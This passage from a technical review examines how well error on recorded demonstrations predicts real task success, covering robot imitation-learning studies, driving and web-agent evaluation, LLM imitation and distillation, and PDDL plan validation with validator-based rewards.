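- any policy spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or about one step per attempt;
- the total reward for an attempt is at most 1;
- the recordings visit each state as often as the optimal policy does, and contain every action in every state a minimum number of times;
- the sets of good actions are large enough, and bad actions are sufficiently worse.

Flawless demonstrations don't meet the third condition because they contain no wrong actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the data is purely expert and the task has no special structure, no method can improve on cloning's worst-case guarantee by more than logarithmic factors.

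Their experiments on simulated robot tasks also show how much the data matter. The table gives success rates in per cent. The noisy data include failed attempts, and the "tuned" column gives results with further adjustments that need no new rollouts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
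| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Without tuning, reinforcement learning beat cloning on only one of the three tasks, by less than three points. The largest gains came from recordings that showed some wrong actions and their results.

### Small errors at critical states

Kumar and colleagues' definition covers all possible actions, including ones that no trained policy would take. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, consider only small departures from the expert's action $a^E(s)$. If $Q(s,a)$ is a score that rises with the chance of success, the criticality of a state is

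$$C(s)=Q\big(s,a^E(s)\big)-\min_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j}Q\big(s,a^E(s)+\delta\big)$$

where $\epsilon_j$ limits the error in each component of the action. To estimate this, they train an adversary that adds small disturbances to a fixed policy's actions and tries to make it fail.

In a demonstration of hammering a nail, criticality peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp. Measures based on the value of all actions missed this moment. One of them, from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), compares the best action with the average one.

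Ordinary cloning can make larger errors in some states than in others. On a cube-stacking task, Ciftci and colleagues found that the policy's errors tended to be larger in more critical states. When they gave those states more weight in training, the success rate rose from 68% to 91%. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. Peg insertion did not improve, apparently because the ordinary policy was already accurate at the critical states.

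Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object, a plausible shortcut, emphasized the wrong states and reduced the average success rate to 2%. The adversarial method avoids this problem but needs rollouts in which the robot may fail, so it can be expensive on real hardware.

### Measuring error only in critical intervals

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, calculate the usual squared error only for the parts of a demonstration where precision matters. In their example, a robot's gripper has to line up carefully with a bottle but can then carry it along many different paths. The carrying takes longer and varies more between demonstrations, so it dominates the error over the whole recording.

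An agent built on a vision-language model finds the critical intervals without any examples from the task. A fresh copy of the agent handles each recording:

1. It scans the whole video for contacts, approaches to a target and repeated attempts.
2. It looks more closely around possible boundaries, at frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart.
3. It marks purposeful contact, starting about 5 centimetres before the robot touches the object, and precise positioning within about 10 centimetres of a target. It also marks visibly difficult or risky handling.
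4. It leaves out long transfers, idle time and most retreats. If the demonstrator tried the same part of the task several times, it keeps only the last attempt.

The next stage makes the predictions resemble what the robot would execute. The policies predict overlapping runs of actions, so several predictions can cover the same moment. If the robot uses temporal ensembling to average these predictions, here from eight successive frames, the offline test does too.

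Dynamic time warping then allows for small differences in timing. If $\tilde a_{t,i}$ is the averaged prediction for step $i$ of the run that starts at frame $t$, and $a_{t,j}$ is the expert's action at step $j$, the error at that frame is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CI}}(t)=\min_{W}\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in W}\lVert\tilde a_{t,i}-a_{t,j}\rVert^2}{n_W}$$

$W$ is an alignment of the two sequences with $n_W$ pairs, as in ordinary dynamic time warping, but it may pair only steps at most $w$ apart. In simulation $w=1$, so the comparison tolerates a difference of one step but not a missing grasp. The policy's score is the median of $\ell_{\mathrm{CI}}$ over all critical frames. Huang and colleagues compare it with the raw error, which is also a median but is taken over all frames without alignment.

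### Twenty-seven policies in simulation

Huang and colleagues tested 27 policy checkpoints, or saved versions of a policy, in 240 simulated rollouts each. Critical-interval error tracked success more closely than raw error did, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.61, where −1 would be ideal. The 95% interval for the improvement was 0.21 to 0.30, which accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of rollouts but not from the choice of policies.

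A developer who picked the policy with the lowest raw error would get one that succeeded in only 10.8% of rollouts. The most successful policy, at 53.3%, was the one with the lowest critical-interval error.

The table gives the rank correlations for groups of checkpoints that differ in only one respect.

| What varies | Checkpoints | Raw error | Critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
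| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Number of training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Among policies trained on different amounts of data, the one trained on 20% of the data had the lowest raw error but also the lowest success rate. The four trained on more data succeeded in 17.5% to 20.0% of rollouts, which is too close to rank them reliably with 240 rollouts each. The policy trained on 20% of the data was clearly the worst, and it also ranked worst by critical-interval error.

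Dividing errors by the size of the action didn't help, as the correlation stayed at +0.90. So the advantage of critical intervals can't come just from actions being smaller there.

When only the number of training steps varied, raw error and critical-interval error both ranked the checkpoints perfectly by success rate. From 20,000 to 100,000 steps, both errors fell at every checkpoint while success rose from 7.5% to 27.5%. Raw error works well in such cases because the policy improves at free and critical steps together.

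Most of the overall gain came from choosing the intervals. Measuring raw error only within them, without any alignment, strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while alignment without the intervals reached only −0.69. The boundaries don't have to be exact, since the correlation remained stable when Huang and colleagues shifted the intervals by up to 40% of their length.

### Results on a real robot

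The real-robot tests covered four tasks, each with unfamiliar environments and with unfamiliar objects. For each task, Huang and colleagues compared four policies trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 object-environment combinations. They ranked the policies by Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of their rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between error and Elo score.

| Task | New environments, raw | New environments, critical | New objects, raw | New objects, critical |
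|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Arrange a mouse | −0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Fold a towel | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Unplug a charger | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

Critical-interval error did better in five of the eight comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one. With only four policies, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The measure led to a better choice of policy in two of the eight cases and made no difference in the other six.

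The results for towels and chargers may be weaker because different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations for those tasks. A policy can then have a high error because it moves differently from the people who recorded the validation demonstrations, even if it performs the task well.

### What critical intervals still miss

Huang and colleagues also note that their measure can penalise a policy for using a valid strategy that no expert demonstrated. If every expert lifts a cup by the handle, a policy that holds it securely by the rim has a high error at the critical moment. They consider the measure less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory, where the robot may grasp accurately every time but pick up the wrong object.

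Even a score limited to critical steps can hide a large error if it combines several of them. If a policy has an error of 0.1 at nine critical steps and an error of 10 at the tenth, its median error is the same as that of a policy with an error of 0.1 at all ten. But if the task requires every step, the one large error may make the policy fail.

In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) encountered a related problem when selecting training demonstrations. In 64 of 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early while lifting an object. Bedi scored four phases of each demonstration separately and averaged the rankings, so the phase with the fault got only a quarter of the weight. This approach was not the best of three selection methods on any of three simulated tasks. The low weight on the faulty phase is a plausible explanation, though results varied widely between training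 runs.

Some failures don't show up in recorded observations, even at the critical steps. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated 281 policies in about 1,700 real trials of picking up a network connector and plugging it in. They also computed 67 measures on recordings. Five of these, which described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was, tracked success at plugging in, but only within one family of policies. None tracked success at picking up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that pickup failures begin when the fingers first touch the connector, and replaying a recording doesn't reproduce how the connector responds to the policy's own grip.

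## How well does error on recorded behaviour predict success in execution?

Held-out error usually shows whether a policy has learned more from more demonstrations. It poorly predicts which of several similarly trained policies will do best, and it can rank different kinds of policy in the wrong order. In Cowling's October 2026 study, which provides the most detailed evidence from a real robot, the policies with the lowest held-out error were the least successful.

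### 82 policies on one arm

Cowling trained four widely used kinds of policy to put the green ball in the basket. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task from scratch. ACT outputs a single estimate of the next 100 joint commands, while Diffusion Policy generates its commands from random noise. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, are vision-language-action models, which their developers had already trained on images, text and recordings from other robots. Cowling adapted only the part of these two models that produces actions.

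Cowling trained each kind of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with every smaller set contained in the larger ones. He repeated the training with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. Each trained policy then attempted the task from the same ten arrangements of the balls, with a 30-second limit. The analysis compares the held-out error of 82 policies with the outcomes of 930 rollouts.

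In a companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), ACT went from 1 success in 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. The pretrained $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 16 of 40 with 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 with 25, then stayed near 70% with more.

### Error as a proxy for the amount of data

Within each kind of policy, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed more often. Cowling then tested whether error helped predict success beyond the number of demonstrations, which a developer already knows. Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every policy the average success rate for its kind and number of demonstrations, so that in the simulated results error could not predict an individual policy's success beyond the effect of how much data it had. The table compares the rank correlations between error and success, where −1 would be ideal. "Trimmed"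 means that Cowling cut the part of each demonstration before the operator's first movement.

| Policy | Observed | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

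The first two columns nearly agree because held-out error closely tracked the amount of data. For every kind of policy, the correlation between held-out error and the logarithm of the number of demonstrations was between −0.95 and −0.99. Ranking the policies by number of demonstrations would have worked about as well as ranking them by held-out error.

None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero, but this is weaker evidence against a relationship than it seems. Most policies had only ten rollouts, and when Cowling tested the same policy twice, the two results differed by an average of 2 successes in ten. Success rates for ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations differed no more than they would by chance, so there was little real variation for the error to predict.

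Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations had held-out errors that differed by only about 1%, but over ten rollouts each, they began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them.

Policies with lower loss on their training demonstrations generally had lower success rates. A policy trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly, so it had the lowest training loss, but it also had the worst success rate. For ACT, the correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

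Held-out error doesn't always fall as the amount of data grows, either, as Huang and colleagues found when it ranked their policies almost backwards.

### Why the ranking across kinds was reversed

Cowling also ranked the kinds of policy after training on 200 demonstrations, counting Diffusion Policy with and without trimming as two entries. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. Swapping one pair of neighbours in either ranking would have made the correlation perfect. With only five entries, a random order would produce a correlation at least this high 5 times in 120. The result is therefore only suggestive on its own, but the recordings of the rollouts help explain it.

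| Policy | Steps that count towards the error | Never started, all rollouts | Succeeded with 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 0 of 300 | 35 of 40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50 | 0 of 200 | 29 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 24 | 15 of 150 | 12 of 30 |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 94 of 200 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 24 | 106 of 110 | 2 of 20 |

ACT had the highest error but also the highest success rate. Part of this reversal comes from the unequal number of steps the models had to predict, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. ACT had the hardest prediction task. At 30 commands per second, it had to predict more than 3 seconds of motion, compared with 0.8 seconds for Diffusion Policy.

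Only SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ had the same test, over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and succeeded in 38% of rollouts, while $\pi_{0.5}$ had an error of 5.11 and succeeded in 73%. The errors differ by less than 3%, which is too little to count as a reversal, but $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded almost twice as often. Nearly all of that difference in success came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved.

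Other studies found that error on recorded behaviour is a poor way to compare different kinds of policy. Abbas and colleagues computed 67 measures on recordings, and none worked for comparing policies that use camera images with policies that use three-dimensional point clouds. The measures' correlations with success in execution were weak or changed sign depending on which policies were compared.

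Lazzati and colleagues ran the same network with and without action chunking. On several household tasks, the held-out error was about the same, but the success rates differed widely.

### The arm that never started

Without trimming, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts because the arm left its resting pose in only 4 of them. The motors worked and the arm followed the policy's commands, but those commands stayed within a few degrees of the starting position.

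Pauses in the demonstrations may explain this. The operator usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all frames. In nearly all of those frames, the correct prediction is to stay still, so a policy that learns to stay at the resting pose predicts most of the pause correctly. In a rollout, however, that policy keeps the arm at rest, so the next camera image again shows an arm at rest, and the policy again holds it still. The inertia problem in driving, where a stopped car stays stopped, has the same form.

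This mistake barely raises the held-out error. A demonstration lasts 514 frames on average, and the error for Diffusion Policy covers 24 steps from each frame. Only the last 23 frames of the pause, less than 5% of an average demonstration, have any of the operator's movement within those 24 steps. After the pause, the recording shows the arm already moving, whatever the policy predicted, and the policy can predict well from those frames.

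Cowling tested this explanation by removing the pauses from the training data. Across four matched pairs of training set and seed, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%). The trimmed policies had slightly higher held-out error, although it was measured on different frames because Cowling had also trimmed the held-out demonstrations. Neither set of errors predicted the rise in success.

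Cowling ran the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days, so something else about the set-up might have changed. To check, Cowling retrained one untrimmed policy and ran it alongside the trimmed ones. The retrained policy failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts.

Pauses in the data don't always cause the failure. ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from the same untrimmed demonstrations and started every time. Cowling also retrained two Diffusion Policy networks on the untrimmed demonstrations, this time keeping a running average of their weights. These networks started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without averaging. Across all the pairs Cowling compared this way, averaging changed held-out error by at most 1.5%. With only two such networks, the improvement may come from variation between training runs rather than from averaging.

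Lighting also affected the results, as the test room was darker than it had been during the demonstrations. In brighter light, five untrimmed Diffusion Policy networks started in 16 of 50 rollouts, up from 2, while SmolVLA improved only from 32 to 36 of 50. Error on held-out demonstrations recorded in the original light can't reveal a failure that depends on the light during execution.

### Rollouts in which the arm did start

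Held-out error predicted success much better once Cowling excluded the rollouts in which the arm never started. For SmolVLA, the error's correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18, but its correlation with success among the rollouts that did start was −0.81. The error was therefore informative about reaching and grasping, but the failures to start had hidden much of that relationship.

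The number of demonstrations may also explain this correlation. Among started rollouts, SmolVLA's success rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, so ranking these policies by number of demonstrations would have predicted their order of success fairly well. The samples were small, with 12 to 32 started rollouts for each number of demonstrations.

As $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on more demonstrations, its held-out error kept falling after its success rate had stopped rising. With 25 or more demonstrations, it put the gripper around the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 rollouts but carried the ball in only 28 to 31, so the extra data did not fix its grip. The four kinds differed mainly in whether the arm started moving and whether the gripper reached the ball. After that they behaved alike, and delivered between 89% and 97% of the balls they carried.

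### Choosing a version during training

Developers also use held-out measures to decide when to stop training. In most supervised learning, they usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, showed that choosing a checkpoint by its validation loss can fail badly. They tested each checkpoint from each simulated run in 50 rollouts. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than the most successful checkpoint. The highest of dozens of noisy success rates is partly due to luck, which exaggerates the smaller drops, but luck can't explain a 100% drop.

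Validation loss and action error can move in opposite directions when the loss measures how well a network repairs corrupted actions. Cowling scored 700 checkpoints and found that the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold. Over the same period, the models' action error stayed level when they were trained on little data and fell by up to 29% when they were trained on 200 demonstrations.

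Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time pulls any corrupted input towards actions it has memorised. The correct action for a new frame isn't among them, so many single repairs pull strongly towards a wrong action and the loss rises. But the policy chooses an action by running the whole chain of repairs, and the result fits the situation better and better.

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) shows that choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can select a policy that never completes the task. In simulation, a robot arm had to move a chess king between two squares specified only by name, such as e4 and a5. Each version of the policy made 1,000 attempts. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, but no policy trained for fewer than about 4,000 updates ever succeeded, however much data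 it had. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%.

Action error was more useful in the chess experiment, but only within a single run, where it fell steadily as training went on. It hardly varied with the amount of training data. After about 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five training sets, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, although success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

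Kripner and Straka measured the error before a final training phase in which the learning rate falls to zero, and success after it, so the comparison isn't quite even. In one case that phase raised success from 29% to 60%. The demonstrator may also have limited how low the error could go, because it was a program that imitated a person by randomly varying its speed and its reaching mistakes, and no policy can predict random variation.

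### Equal errors with unequal costs

Kim, Nah and Lee tested checkpoint selection on a larger scale in *RACE* (2026). They trained ten policies on each of eight simulated two-armed tasks, saved 12 checkpoints from each run and tested every checkpoint in 200 rollouts. The average rank correlation with success was −0.52 for validation loss and +0.22 for squared action error, where −1 is again ideal. Selecting by squared action error never identified the best checkpoint. Both correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.93 to −0.01 for validation loss and includes zero for squared action error.

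Kim and colleagues then ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm. For a diffusion policy, both measures ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse of their true order. For $\pi_{0.5}$, both were moderately helpful. Kim and colleagues suggest that extensive earlier training keeps $\pi_{0.5}$ from overfitting a few demonstrations, so changes in its loss reflect real improvement.

Cowling advises using action error to decide when to stop training. This assumes that success tracks action error during a run. Cowling had rollouts only for final checkpoints and says the assumption is untested. The chess results fit it, but Kim and colleagues' results do not.

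In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added noise to the actions of a policy that puts a lid on a box. They added either a little noise throughout the task or more noise only while the policy lined up the lid. Each change raised the mean squared error by about 2.5%. Over 50 rollouts each, success fell by 4 percentage points when the noise was spread throughout and by 40 when it was added only during alignment.

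Their own measure, RACE, treats these two cases differently while still using only recordings. It allows larger errors at moments where the actions in successful recordings vary a lot, and smaller ones where they agree. An error within the allowance costs nothing. A larger one gives the step a score $p_t$ below 1, and all the scores up to that point are multiplied together:

$$C_t=\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u$$

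The policy's score for a recording is the average of $C_t$ over time. Suppose a policy makes one serious error halfway through, with $p_t=0.1$, and otherwise stays within the allowance. $C_t$ is 1 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so the score is 0.55. If the same error came at the start, the score would be about 0.1. A plain average of the step scores would be close to 1 in both cases. Averaging $C_t$ penalises earlier errors more because a policy may never reach the later part of a recording once it has failed.

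In the simulated tasks, RACE's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.83 with their ranking by success, where 1 is ideal. However, Kim and colleagues adjusted RACE's settings for each task, and it worked less well with one setting shared across tasks. RACE also can't show whether a policy would recover from an error.

### Evidence that closeness carries information

*WorldToken* remains the strongest evidence that held-out error predicts success. It reports a rank correlation of −0.98 between the two across 50 simulated policies, which varied widely in amount of data and network size and had success rates from 14% to 61%.

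The paper also lists each policy's results, so the correlation can be calculated with the amount of data held fixed. Within the groups of ten policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlations are −0.67, −0.66, −0.42, −0.96 and −0.36, in order from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task. Error therefore still helps predict success when the amount of data is the same, but less well and not consistently. The policies in each group include five sizes of network, so they differ more than Cowling's, which differed only in their seeds. *WorldToken* also ran every policy 3,450 times, so luck affected its results much less than Cowling's.

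Policies with slightly lower error could still succeed less often. Giving the policies ten past observations instead of five lowered their error by about 4%, but success fell from 50.7% to 48.3%. Error and success both fell with each of the two training seeds.

Lower error can also go with higher success when the policies are of different kinds. *The Great March 100* (2026) found this on a real robot, where a diffusion policy had larger errors than the other models and completed less of most tasks. But the comparison covers only three models, and other evidence from real robots shows a weaker link. Gao and colleagues cite SIMPLER, an earlier study of six policies for a Google robot, in which accuracy on recordings had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success. Success in a simulator built to look like the real scene had a correlation of 0.92.

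Closeness to demonstrations is more informative when it is measured on what the robot did. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compared the gripper's path in 2,400 simulated rollouts with human demonstrations of the same ten tasks, all of which required putting a bowl on a plate. They used dynamic time warping and divided the result by the length of the paths, which gives an average gap in centimetres.

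| Paths compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with other demonstrations of the same task | 1.64 cm |
| Successful rollouts with demonstrations of the same task | 1.67 cm |
| Failed rollouts with demonstrations of the same task | 3.74 cm |
| Successful rollouts with demonstrations of other tasks | 8.37 cm |

Successful rollouts were about as close to the demonstrations as the demonstrations were to each other, and failed rollouts were more than twice as far away. Even so, a typical failure still looked like an attempt at the task, since failed rollouts were much closer to demonstrations of the right task than successful rollouts were to demonstrations of the wrong one.

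The difference between successful and failed rollouts is partly due to their length. Every failed rollout ran to the limit of 240 commands, while a typical success ended after 102, so a failing arm had more time to wander. Lin and colleagues checked the effect of length in a related comparison between pairs of policies. The two policies in a pair took more similar paths when both succeeded than when only one did. When they looked only at the first 72 commands, this gap shrank to about 39% of its full size.

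Distances for individual pairs also overlapped a good deal, so a single distance can't reliably separate success from failure. And this kind of closeness can't replace rollouts in the way held-out error is supposed to, because measuring it requires running the policy, and you can then check directly whether the bowl is on the plate.

### Driving and computer use

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice between testing on recordings and testing in execution. They can compare the system's planned path with the one a human driver followed over the next few seconds, or let the system drive in a simulator and count collisions, wrong turns and completed routes.

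In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues studied networks that drive from camera images, comparing their prediction error on recorded driving with how well they drove. Networks with the same error could differ greatly in driving performance. Error predicted performance better when the researchers chose the validation recordings and the error measure carefully.

Daniel Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that the system that best predicts recorded driving may not drive best in simulation. They used nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city drives with a simulator. A planner based mainly on simple rules drove best in the simulator but scored poorly on distance to the recorded path. A small network whose only inputs were the centre line of its lane and the car's own recent motion predicted the recorded paths best. It drove much worse in the simulator, where ignoring other vehicles affects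 the result.

Software agents, which operate a computer through clicks and keystrokes, are usually tested on recordings by action matching. The agent is given the screen from one step of a person's recorded session, and the test checks whether it chooses the same button or types the same text. *Mind2Web*, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, scores agents this way. The alternative is to let the agent attempt the task and then inspect the result. In *OSWorld*, from 2024, a program checks the state of the files and applications after the agent has finished.

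Suppose the task is to save a document as a PDF. An agent that uses a keyboard shortcut where the person opened a menu doesn't match the recorded action, but it still produces the right file. Another agent may match nine of ten recorded clicks and then press "Cancel" in the last window, which leaves no file. The second agent scores 90% on action matching but zero when the folder is checked for the file.

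Comparing behaviour with recordings can therefore underestimate or overestimate success in execution. Boyuan Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that web agents completed more tasks on live websites than matching against recordings had suggested, because there was often more than one way to finish a task. In Cowling's experiment, Diffusion Policy performed worse in execution than the recordings had suggested.

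## What do language models learn from demonstrations, the form of an answer or its correctness?

In early 2023, developers hoped to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability the smaller models gain this way. They started with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which had only learned to continue general text. The demonstrations were ChatGPT answers that people had shared publicly, including about 50,000 conversations from one website.

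About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions and programming, the imitation models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Adding more of the same demonstrations didn't raise their scores.

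ChatGPT and the imitation model both answered a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Each wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT correctly named the main addition, a "critic" network that estimates how promising a state is. The imitation model wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. A rater who doesn't know these algorithms can judge the layout and the confident tone, but can't spot the error.

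Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in the factual benchmark. A model fine-tuned on these improved greatly on the benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that every demonstration shows ChatGPT's style, while any particular fact appears in few or none.

### Copying worked solutions

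Developers now often use demonstrations that include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a strong model writes before its answer. Training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs is called distillation. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distillation from long reasoning traces as highly effective, and notes that a small set of good examples is often enough.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an 8-billion-parameter base model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after being fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions to 400,000 prompts. Each problem has a single numerical answer, so a confident style does not raise the score. The company estimates that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

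Supervised fine-tuning can therefore improve correctness as well as style, at least in mathematics. The newer base models are stronger, and the newer demonstrations show how to reach an answer. They also cover one subject densely, as the demonstrations did for the narrow task on which imitation worked in 2023. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) reports that the gains from reasoning traces are uneven, and that a strong teacher model's reasoning can be too difficult for a small student model to learn.

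### What a plan validator checks

Planning problems allow a stricter test, because a program can check every step as well as the final result. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which are facts that must be true before it. It also has effects, which make the facts in $\mathrm{add}(a)$ true and those in $\mathrm{del}(a)$ false. If a state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true, the action is allowed when $\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s$, and the next state is

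$$s'=\big(s\setminus\mathrm{del}(a)\big)\cup\mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan validator carries out this calculation for each action in turn. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) makes three checks:

1. It checks that every action is written correctly.
2. It checks each action's preconditions against the current state.
3. It checks that the final state meets the goal.

In the planning domain Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, blocks A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. This plan is valid:

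| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | The arm is empty, C is on A, and nothing is on C. | The arm holds C. |
| Put down C | The arm holds C. | C is on the table and the arm is empty. |
| Pick up A | The arm is empty, A is on the table, and nothing is on A. | The arm holds A. |
| Stack A on B | The arm holds A, and nothing is on B. | A is on B. |

If a model leaves out "Put down C", the other three actions are still correct and in the right order. But the plan fails at "Pick up A", because the arm is still holding C.

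### Familiar domains and new ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on plans from ten domains. They generated 40,000 demonstrations, each containing the domain's rules, a problem and a plan from a conventional planning program, and set aside a fifth for validation during training. Every plan had passed a check by VAL, a widely used plan validator.

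The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the ten domains used in training. It wrote no valid plans for 500 problems from two domains absent from training, although the prompt gave each domain's rules in full.

Belcamino and colleagues found that the plans for the new domains mostly looked right, with correct syntax, suitable objects for each action and relatively few violated preconditions. The model usually failed because it went in loops or took actions that brought it no closer to the goal. It had learned something about how to write permitted actions, but not how to choose ones that lead to an unfamiliar goal. The researchers caution that they tested only one small model and two new domains, and that training on many more domains might give a different result.

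### Renaming the symbols and changing the format

They also trained the model on two altered versions of the data. In one, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with codes such as "a_0" and "o_7", using different codes in each problem. In the other, they removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from each plan. Neither change affects the logic of a problem. The table gives the percentage of valid plans for five of the ten familiar domains, the average over all ten, and the new domains. The last column gives the results after training with rewards from the validator.

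| Domain | Original data | Renamed symbols | Compact format | Compact format, validator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average of ten familiar domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Two new domains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the surface form sharply reduced performance in a few domains but made little difference in most. Excluding Maintenance, renaming the symbols lowered the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%. Excluding Blocksworld and Floor-tile, the compact format averaged 80.6%, slightly above the original's 79.9%. These results support a narrower conclusion than that of Belcamino and colleagues, who infer from the lower overall averages that the model depends heavily on surface form.

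Some of this may be chance, since the researchers trained each version only once. Even with the original data, the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 96% after one pass through the demonstrations to 50% after two, then rose to 90% after three. The renaming test also changes two things at once. The codes carry no meaning, and they differ between problems, so the model can't learn what a particular code stands for.

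### Rewarding valid plans

The validator can also supply a training signal. Belcamino and colleagues had the model write three plans for each problem and gave each plan a reward:

- 1 if it was valid and reached the goal
- 0.1 if it could be carried out but did not reach the goal
- −0.1 if it violated a precondition
- 0 for syntax errors and other failures

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each plan with the others for the same problem. If three plans receive rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is about 0.33, so training makes the first plan more likely and the other two less likely. If all three fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The researchers therefore started with a model that had trained for one pass on the compact-format demonstrations and wrote valid plans 51.9% of the time.

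That figure reached 80.1% after half a pass of reward training and ended at 78.1%. Three passes of supervised fine-tuning in the same format reached only 72.2%. A plan that works can earn the reward even if it differs from the demonstration. But results in Parking fell from 62% to 14%, and the overall average stayed below the 82.9% that supervised fine-tuning reached with the original format. Each pass of reward training also took about five times as long.

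The success rate on the two new domains stayed at zero after reward training. All the rewards came from problems in the ten familiar domains, so the training did not directly encourage the model to handle others.

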